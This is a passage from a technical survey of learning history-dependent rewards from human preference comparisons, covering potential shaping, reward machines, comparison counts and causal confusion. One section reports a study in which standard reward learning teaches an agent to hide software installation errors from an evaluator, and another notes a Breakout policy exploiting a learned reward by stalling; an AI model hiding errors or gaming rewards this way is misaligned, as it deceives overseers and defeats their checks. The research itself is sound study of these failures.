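### Dividing the return into step rewards

Even if comparisons of complete episodes have fixed every return, the step rewards can vary. Let $x_t$ be the history after $t$ steps, and let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to a history. Adding the change in $\Phi$ to each step reward gives

$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t).$$

Over an episode of $n$ steps, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel:

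$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r'_t=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r_t+\Phi(x_n)-\Phi(x_0).$$

If $\Phi$ has the same value at the end of every complete episode, the two rewards' returns differ only by a constant, so they give the same answers. Conversely, any two rewards whose returns on complete episodes differ only by a constant are related by such a $\Phi$. Let $\Phi(x_t)$ be the difference between their totals after $t$ steps. This function turns one reward into the other and has the same value at the end of every complete episode.

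The technique is called potential shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 for functions of the current state. With a discount factor, the added term becomes $\gamma\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t)$. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine a Markov reward up to such shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward on transitions the agent can never reach. Shaping a Markov reward involves at most one free number per state, while shaping a history-dependent reward involves one for every unfinished history, so allowing memory greatly increases the ambiguity.

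In the key example, suppose that the treasure pays only once and that every recorded agent that found the key went on to the treasure. Let $\Phi$ be 1 from the moment the agent picks up the key until it reaches the treasure, and 0 at all other times. Adding the changes in $\Phi$ to "0 for the key, 1 for the treasure" produces "1 for the key, 0 for a treasure after it". The two rewards agree on all the recorded episodes but not on one that stops after the key:

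| Episode | Return if the treasure pays | Return if the key pays |
|---|---|---|
| West, key, east, treasure | 1 | 1 |
| East, treasure, west, end | 0 | 0 |
| West, key, end | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the third episode with either of the others shows whether the treasure or the key gives the reward. Evaluators prefer the first episode to the third 73 per cent of the time if it is the treasure, and half the time if it is the key. On the ring of four positions, the original comparison between A and B is enough to show this, because trajectory B reaches the key at its last step.

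Evaluators can compare the beginning of an episode with the same beginning plus one more step. The difference in return is the reward for that step, so a full set of these comparisons determines the reward after every history. Skalse and colleagues prove that for Markov rewards, noisy comparisons of all possible fragments, including single steps compared with an empty fragment, determine the reward for every step possible in the environment. When rewards depend on history, the fragments must start at the beginning of an episode, or the model must take the preceding history as input.

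Most projects compare clips of equal length. Such comparisons determine the returns of all two-step beginnings up to one constant, those of all three-step beginnings up to another, and so on, so they can't detect a bonus of 0.1 per step. If the agent later works in an environment where episodes end at the treasure or after 100 steps, this bonus rewards delay. Reaching the treasure at step 4 earns 1.4, while waiting until step 100 to reach it earns 11. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the bonus.

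Evaluators can also misunderstand the question. Someone who expects the episode to continue may prefer the clip with the key because the key could lead to the treasure later, as in the regret model of Knox and colleagues. That preference would suggest that getting the key itself earns reward, even if the person cares only about the treasure. The instructions should say that the episode is over, for example because the battery ran out.

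### When the division affects the policy

The division makes no difference if evaluators have compared every kind of episode the agent can produce and the agent maximises the undiscounted return, because every policy then has the same expected return under both rewards, apart from the constant.

The recorded episodes in the key example do not meet the first condition. No recorded agent stopped after finding the key, but a new agent could. If the reward is given for finding the key, an agent that has found it has already received all the reward and has no reason to continue to the treasure. The training loss does not reveal this problem because both rewards fit the recorded episodes equally well.

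Discounting can also lead to different policies. Suppose one route reaches a key at step 2 and the treasure at step 20, and another reaches a key at step 5 and the treasure at step 8. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at the treasure is worth 0.12 on the first route and 0.43 on the second, so the agent takes the second. If the reward is at the key instead, it is worth 0.81 on the first route and 0.59 on the second, so the agent takes the first, which is slower to reach the treasure. This happens when a team fits undiscounted returns and then trains the policy with a discount.

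If only complete episodes are available, the team can assign the whole predicted return to the last step. This avoids dividing the return arbitrarily among the steps, but the agent gets no feedback until the episode ends.

### Identifying the memory

Comparisons never fix the coordinates of a recurrent network's memory. Let $U$ be any invertible transformation of the memory vector, such as a rotation. A second network can start from $Uh_0$ and use

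$$d'(h,s,a)=U\,d(U^{-1}h,s,a),\qquad R'(s,a,h)=R(s,a,U^{-1}h).$$

The second network gives the same reward as the first after every history. The data therefore cannot determine which number in the vector stores the key, and this may change from one training run to the next. But the transformation preserves which histories share a vector, so the "key" and "no key" groups that Early and colleagues found would remain separate.

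For a reward machine, the equivalent change is renaming the states. Corazza and colleagues prove that machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policy, even if their states have different names. A machine may also have redundant states, and searching for the smallest machine removes them.

However, the smallest machine depends on how the return is divided into step rewards. Suppose that all episodes have the same length and reaching the treasure is rewarded once. A machine that gives the reward at the treasure needs three states: "no key", "has key" and "already rewarded". A machine that gives it at the first key needs only two, because nothing after the key affects the reward. If every recorded agent with the key went on to the treasure, both machines fit the comparisons. A search for the smallest machine would return the two-state one, which gives the agent the full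 reward even if it stops at the key. Weighted automata have the same problem, since the smallest one is unique only up to the placement of the weights along its paths.

A better criterion uses only differences between returns. Two histories $x$ and $x'$ need different memory states if there are two continuations $y$ and $z$ for which

$$G(xy)-G(xz)\ne G(x'y)-G(x'z).$$

Potential shaping cannot change either side of the comparison. To test the memory of the key, evaluators compare "treasure" with "passage" as endings to an episode with the key, then to an episode without it. A 73 per cent preference with the key and 50 per cent without it means that the memory must distinguish the two histories.

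The environment may prevent this test. In the earlier example of the locked door, a machine with one state that always gives a reward for reaching the treasure agrees with the correct machine on every possible episode. Xu and colleagues' search would return this machine, because it looks for the smallest one that fits. The machine fails if somebody leaves the door open, because the agent then goes straight to the treasure.

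*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab et al., 2025) sets a weaker standard, under which two machines are equivalent if their optimal policies produce the same observable behaviour in a given environment. Two machines that always give the same rewards for the same events meet this standard, but so do many pairs that give different rewards. Machines that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another.

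Any data that one could calculate from the expected returns of actions, including several kinds of expert behaviour, determine only a reward's average over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that, where the transition probabilities change, a reward that depends on the next state can fit the old data perfectly and still have any average under the new probabilities. Noisy comparisons of trajectories are more informative because the evaluator sees which state came next, but they still leave open the rewards for transitions that were impossible before. For the locked door, evaluators would need to judge simulated episodes with the door open.

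### Evaluators who see only part of the trajectory

Comparing the right episodes is not enough if the evaluator cannot see the relevant fact. Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees part of a trajectory, forms a belief about the rest and compares expected returns under that belief.

Suppose a video shows the agent at the treasure but not whether it has the key, and the evaluator considers the two possibilities equally likely. The evaluator's answers then determine only the average of the two returns. An average of 0.5 fits returns of 1 with the key and 0 without it, but also 0 and 1, or -4 and 5. If no other clip shows whether the agent has the key, even unlimited answers cannot determine which pair is correct.

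Lang and colleagues collect the evaluator's beliefs in a matrix $\mathbf B$, with a row for each thing the evaluator might see and a column for each possible trajectory. The evaluator's answers determine $\mathbf BG$ up to a constant, where $G$ is the return function. An error $D$ in $G$ is therefore undetectable if $\mathbf BD=0$ and some allowed reward produces the return $G+D$. They call the set of such errors the ambiguity.

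The second condition is useful for Markov rewards, because changing the return of one trajectory also changes the returns of others that contain the same states. In one of the paper's two main examples, this removes all the ambiguity. With unrestricted memory, every return function can be produced by some reward, so every error with $\mathbf BD=0$ remains possible. A limit on the memory can therefore help determine what the evaluator did not see, if the limit is correct.

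Their other example is an agent that installs graphics software and can hide error messages. If the evaluator seldom suspects hidden errors, standard reward learning teaches the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues also simulated a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs. This learner found the optimal policy in three of the four cases across the two examples, while the standard method found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the answers had left the return ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the answers determine only an average of the two returns.

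In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns. For the key task, it is simpler to show evaluators whether the agent has the key.

### Testing whether the data can separate two models

A team with two candidate machines can check in advance whether its data could ever distinguish them. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) studies this problem for environments whose observations depend on history through a finite automaton. The observations can include rewards that take finitely many values. If two models give the same probability to every history the data-collecting policy can produce, these probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, so no amount of data changes the odds between the models.

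In one example, an agent can wait or run. The first model stores whether the first observation was "left" or "right" and reveals it again when the agent runs. The second model has no memory, and all its observations are coin flips. An agent that always waits sees coin flips under both models, so its data can never show that the memory exists, even though it visits each of the first model's two memory states half the time. To detect the memory, the agent must also take the action that reveals the difference between those states.

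Murjani and Patel's algorithm, PEC, runs the two models side by side. It looks for a reachable pair of states in which one of the policy's actions leads to different observation probabilities. If no such pair exists, the data cannot separate the models. Repeating the search with more actions allowed gives the shortest missing experiment, which in the example is to wait once and then run. PEC agreed with an exhaustive check on 3,700 pairs of models, and took under five seconds to search about a million pairs of states.

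Designing the experiment matters most when the difference appears late. In the four small benchmark environments, random actions provided about as much evidence as the designed experiments. In a corridor of eight rooms with the informative action at the far end, 25 designed episodes provided about 38 times as much evidence, measured in log odds, as 25 random ones.

The cancellation argument also applies to comparisons. If two rewards agree on the probability of every answer the dataset could contain, more answers will not change the odds between them. However, the search must change because comparisons do not reveal the reward at each step. PEC would report a difference between rewarding the key and rewarding the treasure as soon as the agent picked up the key, even if the dataset contained only complete episodes on which the two rewards agree.

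A search for comparisons should instead track the running difference between the two machines' totals. It would explore every reachable combination of an environment state and a state from each machine, and record the difference on arrival. If episodes have a time limit, the environment state should include a step counter. If two routes reach the same combination with different running differences, adding the same ending to both gives two episodes whose comparison separates the machines. Otherwise, each combination has a single running difference, and the machines are separable only if it varies among the combinations where episodes can end. For the two key rewards, the running difference is -1 while the agent is carrying the key to the treasure and 0 at other times. The missing data are comparisons between episodes that end while the agent is carrying the key to the treasure and episodes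 that end at any other point.

Both versions of the search need two explicit candidates. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether a dataset identifies one model within a whole class.

### Choosing data for the purpose

The table assumes unlimited answers from evaluators who see all the relevant facts. Noisy answers must follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known scale.

| What the project needs | When it is enough | Data that identify it | What remains unknown |
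|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of trajectories | Picking the best attempt, or planning when outcomes are certain | Comparisons that connect all the trajectories, with or without noise | How much better one trajectory is than another |
| Return | Training a policy on complete episodes in the same environment | Noisy comparisons that connect every kind of episode the agent can produce | A constant, and how the return divides into steps |
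| Step reward | Changing when episodes end, or adding a discount | Noisy comparisons of episode beginnings of different lengths, including an empty one | Rewards after histories that nobody compared |
| Machine | Moving to a new environment, or checking the rules | The data for step rewards, plus event sequences that only the new environment allows | Names of states, and any redundant states |

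## Estimating how many comparisons are needed

Unlimited answers would reveal everything that comparisons can identify, but a real project can collect only a limited number. How many it needs depends largely on how many different rewards the model could represent.

Suppose an environment has 10 state-action pairs and every episode lasts 10 steps. A Markov reward then consists of 10 numbers. If any pair can follow any pair, there are $10^{10}$ trajectories, so a model that can give each trajectory an arbitrary score must learn ten billion numbers.

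A reward machine lies between these extremes. Take a machine with $n$ states, $m$ events (counting "no event" as one) and $v$ possible outputs, and attach the outputs to the states, as in a Moore machine. Each of the $nm$ combinations of a state and an event can lead to any of the $n$ states, and each state can have any of the $v$ outputs. Describing one machine therefore takes

$$nm\log_2 n+n\log_2 v$$

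bits. The number of environment states and the length of the episode do not matter, because the machine reads only events.

### From bits to comparisons

Suppose the evaluator never makes mistakes and the team draws pairs of trajectories independently at random. A machine that mispredicts more than a share $\epsilon$ of such pairs has a chance below $1-\epsilon$ of fitting one answer, and below $(1-\epsilon)^N\le e^{-\epsilon N}$ of fitting $N$ answers. With $M$ candidate machines, the chance that any of these bad ones fits all the answers is below $Me^{-\epsilon N}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

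$$N\ge\frac1\epsilon\left(\ln M+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

comparisons. Learning theorists call this the finite-class bound. The table gives its value for an error of 5 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent. The machines have three events and two outputs.

| Model | Bits | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with 2 states | 8 | 170 |
| Machine with 3 states | 17 | 300 |
| Machine with 10 states | 110 | 1,580 |
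| Markov reward with two possible values for each of 10 pairs | 10 | 200 |
| Any pass/fail verdict for each trajectory | 10 billion | 140 billion |

The machine for the key and the treasure needs three states in this form, so about 300 perfect answers would be enough. Learning a reward with a small memory therefore doesn't take many more comparisons than learning a Markov reward, as long as somebody has defined the events. The bound also depends on the number of events. For a four-state machine in OfficeWorld, it is about 28,500 if all 256 combinations of the eight events count as labels, and about 1,110 if at most one event can occur per step.

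### What the bound leaves out

*Noise* raises the number of comparisons needed. If evaluators give the wrong answer with probability $\eta$, independently each time, the team can choose the machine that contradicts the fewest answers. A similar argument then gives the earlier bound divided by $1-2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$. An error rate of 10 per cent multiplies the bound by 2.5, to about 430 comparisons for two states and 3,950 for ten. An error rate of 27 per cent, which the Bradley-Terry formula gives when the returns differ by 1, multiplies it by almost 9.

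*Unknown events* increase the number of bits needed. Assigning each of the 10 state-action pairs to one of three events takes another 16 bits, or about 220 comparisons without noise. If the states are camera images, there is no finite list of pairs to assign, so the bound no longer applies.

*Well-chosen questions* can reduce the number of comparisons needed. At best, each two-way answer halves the remaining candidates, so 8 answers could identify the two-state machine and 110 the ten-state one. Few algorithms come close. REMAP's limit for a four-state machine was about 600 comparisons. However, REMAP recovers the machine exactly, while the finite-class bound allows an error of 5 per cent.

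That error is an average over the pairs in the data. If having the key affects the preference in only 4 per cent of them, a machine that ignores the key meets the target. Lowering the permitted error to 1 per cent would rule that machine out, but would take five times as many comparisons. Including more pairs in which the key matters usually takes fewer.

### Guarantees for noisy comparisons

Several theoretical papers replace the finite list of machines with a continuous family of rewards and assume that the answers are noisy. Usually, the agent runs two policies in each round, and an evaluator compares the resulting trajectories. The regret is the total amount by which these policies fall short of the best one. If the regret over $K$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, the average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

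Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, assume that the return is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the whole trajectory. The features can depend on history. In the key task, two would be enough: the number of steps at the treasure with the key and the number without it. The learner only has to find the weights. If it also knows the environment's transition probabilities, its regret is at most

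$$\tilde O(\kappa d\sqrt K),$$

where the tilde means that the expression omits logarithmic factors. If the transitions are unknown, terms that grow with the number of states and actions come on top. A designer who can list the right features therefore pays no extra price for memory, but one who leaves out "steps at the treasure with the key" cannot make up for it with more answers.

The factor $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible differences in return. It is about 5 if returns differ by at most 1, about 150 if by up to 5, and about 22,000 if by up to 10. At a difference of 10, evaluators choose the better trajectory 99.995 per cent of the time, so their answers are almost no help in telling a difference of 10 from one of 11. These are worst-case values, but they are a good reason to compare trajectories of similar quality.

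Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, make weaker assumptions. The probability of preferring one trajectory to another can be any function from a known family, whether or not a return explains it. They assume only that some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. The regret is at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d_P HK\log N_P}+\sqrt{d_T K\log N_T}\Big),$$

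where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. The first term is the cost of learning the environment's transitions and the second that of learning the preferences. For a family of preference functions, $N_T$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely. For a finite list of machines it is at most the length of the list, so $\log N_T$ is in effect the number of bits counted above. The eluder dimension $d_T$ is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer could still be a surprise after all the earlier ones. $N_P$ and $d_P$ are the same quantities for the transitions.

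If the preference probability is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $d_T$ and $\log N_T$ both grow roughly in proportion to $d$, so the second term becomes about $d\sqrt K$. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better on every such problem, apart from logarithmic factors. A learner therefore needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons to keep the average shortfall below $\epsilon$. The lower bound covers only the linear case. Their algorithm is too slow for practical use, which they attribute to the non-Markovian feedback.

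In both of these methods, an evaluator has to answer questions while the agent is still exploring. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two tasks. The agent first learns the transitions without any human input. The algorithm then selects pairs of policies whose features differ in ways that the pairs selected so far do not cover, and collects a trajectory from each policy. Only then do people compare the trajectories, in a single batch. The number of human answers is

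$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

leaving out factors for the episode length and the size of the features and weights. By their calculation, the method of Pacchiano and colleagues needs $(|S|^2|A|d+\kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$ answers, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid of 108 cells with 4 actions, 10 features and returns that differ by at most 1, the first term in the bracket is about 467,000 and the second about 2,600. The agent still has to collect about as many trajectories as before, but people no longer have to judge most of them.

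Unlike the other two papers, this one assumes that the return is a sum of step rewards, each a weighted sum of features of the current state and action, so the designer must put any memory into the state. With one feature for each state-action pair, adding the state of a known machine with $n$ states multiplies $d$ by $n$ and the bound by $n^2$. For example, adding one bit for the key would multiply the bound by four.

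Zhan and colleagues also consider evaluators who compare two actions in the same state by the best return still possible after each. The exponential factor then depends on how much a single action can change that return, which is often far less than the range of returns.

### Feedback before the end of the episode

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) treats the memory as hidden. In its model, the evaluator has an internal state, such as a reader's mood or confidence in a text, that depends on everything so far. Reward machines are a special case of this model. The evaluator gives feedback at $p$ fixed points in each episode.

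One way to handle such a reward is to treat the whole history as the state, but this makes even the transitions expensive to learn, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the episode length. Kausik and colleagues avoid this expense by learning the transitions over the original states, where they are still Markovian. If the internal state is a fixed function of the history from a known family, and the evaluator gives pass/fail feedback, their algorithm needs

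$$\tilde O\left(\frac{p^2H|S|^2|A|+p^2d_Ed_C}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. Here $d_E$ is the eluder dimension of the reward family and $d_C$ the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate it. They also show how to adapt methods of this type to comparisons. The agent must choose both policies from among those that might still be the best, since an agent that simply tries to win comparisons would keep pairing a good policy with a terrible one.

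The reward term can still be very large. Their example is a combination lock with $H$ digits and $A$ options for each. If the only feedback comes at the end, every algorithm's regret is at least of order $\sqrt{A^HK}$. If the lock clicks whenever a digit and all those before it are correct, the relevant measure of difficulty falls from about $A^H$ to $A$. For four digits with ten options each, the agent may have to try 10,000 combinations without clicks but at most 40 digits with them. If the clicks were faint and the agent sometimes missed them, it would have to repeat some attempts.

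The lock example also shows a weakness in counting bits. Choosing one of 10,000 combinations takes only 13 bits, and the finite-class bound puts the error below 5 per cent after about 240 random attempts. But a model in which the lock never opens is already wrong on only 0.01 per cent of random attempts. The bound guarantees good predictions on the available data, which may contain almost no examples of success.

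Intermediate feedback helps with the lock because each correct digit earns a reward. In the key task, picking up the key earns no reward, so an evaluator who reports only rewards would give no useful feedback at that step. For intermediate feedback to help there, a team would also have to ask about progress, such as whether the agent has met the conditions for a later reward, and record those answers separately from the reward.

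### Labels for trajectories and labels for steps

An evaluator who judges whole trajectories gives less detail than one who scores every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this loss is smaller than it seems if the return is a sum of Markov rewards.

They start with a fixed set of $N$ trajectories, each labelled with its return, on a scale from 0 to 1. They fit a step reward by least squares and use it to estimate the expected return of a new policy. The error in this estimate is at most of the order of

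$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards and $C$ measures coverage. To find $C$, one compares how often the new policy and the recorded agents reach each state-action pair at each step, and takes the largest ratio. The same theorem holds for Bradley-Terry comparisons, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of returns.

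The obvious proof would use the largest ratio between a whole trajectory's probability under the new policy and its probability under the recorded agents. The new bound uses the ratio for single steps instead. Suppose the recorded agents choose at random between two actions at each of $H$ steps, and the new policy always chooses the first. The ratio is then 2 for single steps and $2^H$ for trajectories. Ignoring constants, the new bound requires $2H^3$ labels and the obvious one requires $2^H$. For 20 steps, the new bound gives 16,000 and the obvious one about a million. For 30 steps, they give 54,000 and about a billion. The new bound is no improvement for short episodes; for 10 steps, it gives 2,000 and the obvious one gives 1,024.

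The gap between the two types of label therefore does not grow exponentially, but it can still be large. In an example from *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), one of two actions earns more by a small amount $\Delta$ at every step, and the label for a trajectory is either 0 or $H$ and is correct on average. The standard deviation of this label is about $H/2$, compared with one half for a separate 0-or-1 label on each step. Detecting the better action at a given step therefore takes about $H^2$ times as many trajectories, or 100 times as many for 10 steps.

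Jia and colleagues' result also applies only to fixed data. For agents that explore while they learn, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a fundamental separation between feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps.

#### Where the proof needs a Markov reward

The predicted returns could be nearly correct even if the step rewards have large errors, because an overestimate early in an episode could cancel an underestimate later. A new policy might combine the early and late parts differently, so that the errors no longer cancel.

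The proof rules this out using states that the recorded agents often visit. Suppose trajectories reach a crossing by route $a$ or $b$ and leave it by route $c$ or $d$. With Markov transitions, the route out does not depend on the route in once an agent is at the crossing, so the data contain all four combinations. If the errors on $a$ and $b$ differed, the errors on the complete trajectories would differ too, whichever route out the agents took. Small errors on complete trajectories therefore mean that $a$ and $b$ have nearly the same error, as do $c$ and $d$, so a new policy can combine the routes in other proportions without producing a large total error. This might fail at states that the recorded agents rarely visit, but the coverage ratio limits how often the new policy visits them.

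This argument requires the reward on the way out to be the same whichever way the agent came in. If it is, three returns determine the fourth:

$$G(bd)=G(ad)+G(bc)-G(ac).$$

Now let $b$ pass the key and $d$ pass the treasure, while $a$ and $c$ pass nothing. The returns of $ad$, $bc$ and $ac$ are all 0, so a Markov model predicts 0 for $bd$, but the correct return is 1. The other three trajectories cover the key and the treasure separately, but only a label for $bd$ can show that the combination earns a reward.

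With unrestricted memory, the data must cover whole histories, and the ratio is exponential again. Jia and colleagues similarly point out that if a language model's state contains all the text so far, covering the states essentially means covering the trajectories.

Knowing the machine avoids most of this loss, because the coverage ratio is then computed over pairs of an environment state and a machine state. Suppose that at some step 10 per cent of the recorded agents are at the treasure but only 2 per cent are there with the key, and that the new policy is there with the key 80 per cent of the time. The ratio is 8 for the environment state alone and 40 for the pair, so the bound is five times as many labels when the machine state is included.

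The argument also seems to extend to an unknown machine with few states. The difference between the true reward and a candidate reward depends on the environment state, the true machine's state and the candidate's state, which together are Markov. The data would have to cover every combination of these that the new policy reaches. If each machine has $n$ states, there are at most $n^2$ times as many combinations as environment states, rather than exponentially many.

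### Label counts in experiments

The table compares the finite-class bound with the number of labels in some of the earlier experiments.

| Model | Labels | Source of labels | Finite-class bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a known formula (Karagulle and colleagues) | 50 comparisons per person | People | None |
| Reward networks for simulated robots (Kim and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset | People | None |
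| Fourth Tomita language (Shah and colleagues) | 84 comparisons and 7 ratings, chosen by the learner | Program | 340 |
| Garden robot (Rahmani and Fu) | About 10,000 comparisons of random pairs | Program | 870 |
| Recurrent networks (Early and colleagues) | 5,000 exact returns per small task | Program | None |

For the Tomita language, choosing which questions to ask reduced the number of labels well below the bound for random pairs, though the learner also used equivalence queries. The garden robot task needed more than ten times its bound, which assumes an automaton with six states, three events and four outcomes. This is partly because Rahmani and Fu required the exact automaton and partly because their algorithm needs a characteristic sample.

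This way of counting does not work for the networks, which have thousands of adjustable weights. Some of the networks trained by Kim and colleagues produced useful policies after only a few hundred answers. The number of weights is a poor measure of how much a network can learn from little data, and a policy can succeed with a reward that is only roughly right. The number of answers in such a study also depends on how many the researchers were willing to collect, which may be more or less than the task required.

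### Reading a learning curve

The practical way to estimate how many comparisons a network needs is to train it on growing subsets of the comparisons and plot the average loss on held-out ones. Plotting the curves for a Markov model and a history-dependent model together shows whether memory lowers the loss enough to justify the extra data it needs.

Each curve is the sum of a floor, which is the loss the model would reach with unlimited data, and the extra loss from having too little data. By a standard large-sample approximation, the extra loss is about $q/(2N)$ for a model with $q$ parameters fitted to $N$ comparisons. A Markov model usually has a higher floor if the task needs memory, but it approaches that floor with fewer comparisons.

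Suppose the Markov model has 10 parameters and the history-dependent one has 100. In a tenth of the pairs, only the order of events differs, and evaluators prefer key-then-treasure 90 per cent of the time. On these pairs, as in the earlier example of swapped loops, the lowest possible losses are 0.693 for the Markov model and 0.325 for the other. If both models can fit the remaining pairs equally well, their floors differ by 0.037. The curves cross where

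$$\frac{100-10}{2N}=0.037,$$

at about 1,200 comparisons. With fewer, the Markov model predicts better even though it is wrong about the task. If only 1 per cent of the pairs depend on order, the crossing moves to about 12,000. A Markov model that wins on a few hundred random pairs is therefore weak evidence that the task is Markov. Plotting the loss on swapped loops separately makes the difference visible much earlier.

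The approximation also helps predict how many more comparisons a model needs. If the held-out loss is 0.50 after 500 comparisons and 0.45 after 1,000, a curve of the form $a+b/N$ has a floor $a$ of 0.40 and a slope $b$ of 50. Getting within 0.01 of the floor would take about 5,000 comparisons in total. Large networks often improve more slowly than this, so a third point on the curve is a useful check before ordering more labels.

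A lower curve for the history-dependent model does not prove that the evaluators' judgments depend on history, as the maze results of Kim and colleagues showed. Measuring the curves again with answers from a program that uses a Markov reward shows how much of the gap between them comes from the network's design. Both models also need equally careful tuning at every data size.

A small test set can also hide a real gap between two models or produce a false one. With 200 held-out comparisons and an accuracy of 75 per cent, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Scoring both models on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty in their difference, and repeating the training on several random subsets shows how much the curves vary. All clips from an episode should go to either training or testing, because a model that has memorised an episode can look accurate when it is tested on other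 clips from it.

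## Testing whether the model remembers the wrong things

A model can predict held-out answers well and still misjudge why the evaluators gave them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the evaluator always prefers the large one. A reward for picking up red boxes fits all these answers, but it favours the wrong box once the small one is red and the large one is blue. Mistaking a spurious feature, such as colour here, for the evaluator's reason is called causal confusion.

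Training selects one of the two rewards, or a mixture of them, for reasons unrelated to what the evaluator wants. Held-out pairs that show the same two boxes do not expose the mistake.

### What a memory can pick up

Even a Markov reward can favor longer episodes, because a small positive reward at every step adds up. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), the learned reward gave a high expected return to a Breakout policy that never released the ball and ran for 99,994 steps until the emulator timed out. Length is also a familiar spurious feature in language-model training, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to filter it out.

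A reward model with memory can also make the reward depend on elapsed time, the route the agent took and how it behaved early in the episode. For example, a recurrent network can count steps even if the recorded state contains no clock, and then reward whatever tends to happen late in successful episodes.

The route becomes informative about an agent's history when the recorded agents have settled into habits. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In one of its tasks, an agent collects a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the far end, but its observations do not show whether it has the key. A trained agent always takes the same path, so it can infer from its position that it has the key. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the agent's latest behaviour, did badly when they were started close to the door. The experiment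 tested policies, but a reward model fitted to recordings of such agents would have the same correlation in its training data.

An agent's early behaviour can reveal how skilled it is. Suppose half of the recorded agents always take the best action and the other half act at random 60 per cent of the time. Only 1 per cent of the second group get through the first five steps without a random action. A network with memory can therefore identify a skilled agent almost immediately and predict that the evaluator will prefer its trajectory. The learned reward may then be high after a good start, regardless of what the agent does afterwards.

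The closest evidence that memory makes confusion worse comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. Repeating the previous action is correct at every step except the one when the light turns green. A network that sees earlier observations can work out the previous action and repeat it, so it predicts the expert almost perfectly but never drives off. Several earlier studies had found that giving a policy a longer history improved its predictions on held-out demonstrations but reduced the reward it earned. When Wen and colleagues trained policies for six simulated robots on the current and previous observations, each policy's actions were easier to predict from its own past actions than the expert's were from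 the expert's past actions.

Removing the previous action from the input does not solve this, because, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out, networks commonly recover that action from the observations. A reward model could likewise reconstruct a clock or a route that the designer deleted from the record.

### The key or the left door

Suppose the key lies in a room with two doors. Every successful agent in the data entered by the left door, picked up the key and went on to the treasure. Every unsuccessful agent entered by the right door and reached the treasure without the key. Evaluators prefer the successful trajectories 90 per cent of the time, so the two groups' returns should again differ by about 2.2.

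These answers fit a reward of 2.2 for reaching the treasure with the key, a reward of 2.2 for reaching it after the left door, or a reward of 1.1 for each of these two facts. In a simple linear model, weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights, favours the even split because $1.1^2+1.1^2$ is half of $2.2^2$. The network could also have learned to require both facts or to accept either one.

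Four probe trajectories separate these possibilities. All should take the same number of steps and end the same way at the treasure. The table shows the return each model predicts.

| Probe | Key matters | Door matters | Half each | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door, key | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Left door, no key | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Right door, key | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.2 |
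| Right door, no key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The data already contain the first and last combinations, so those two probes only check the model's fit. The other two are both needed. For instance, a model that gives reward only when both facts hold gives the correct return for "left door, no key" and is wrong only about "right door, key".

The even split is dangerous because it looks nearly right. If the treasure gives a reward at every step, an agent that has entered by the left door skips the key whenever fetching it would take more than half of the remaining time.

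It is harder to think of the door as a possible explanation than to rule it out, which takes only a few answers. If evaluators compare "right door, key" with "left door, no key", the correct model predicts a 90 per cent preference for the first and the door model predicts 10 per cent. Each answer changes the odds between the two models by a factor of 9, so if four out of five answers favour the key, the odds in favour of the correct model are multiplied by 729.

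### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of causal confusion in rewards learned from comparisons. Its main tasks use simulated robot arms. The arm must bring its tip to a target in Reacher, bring food on a spoon to a person's mouth in Feeding, and scratch a spot on a person's arm in Itch Scratching.

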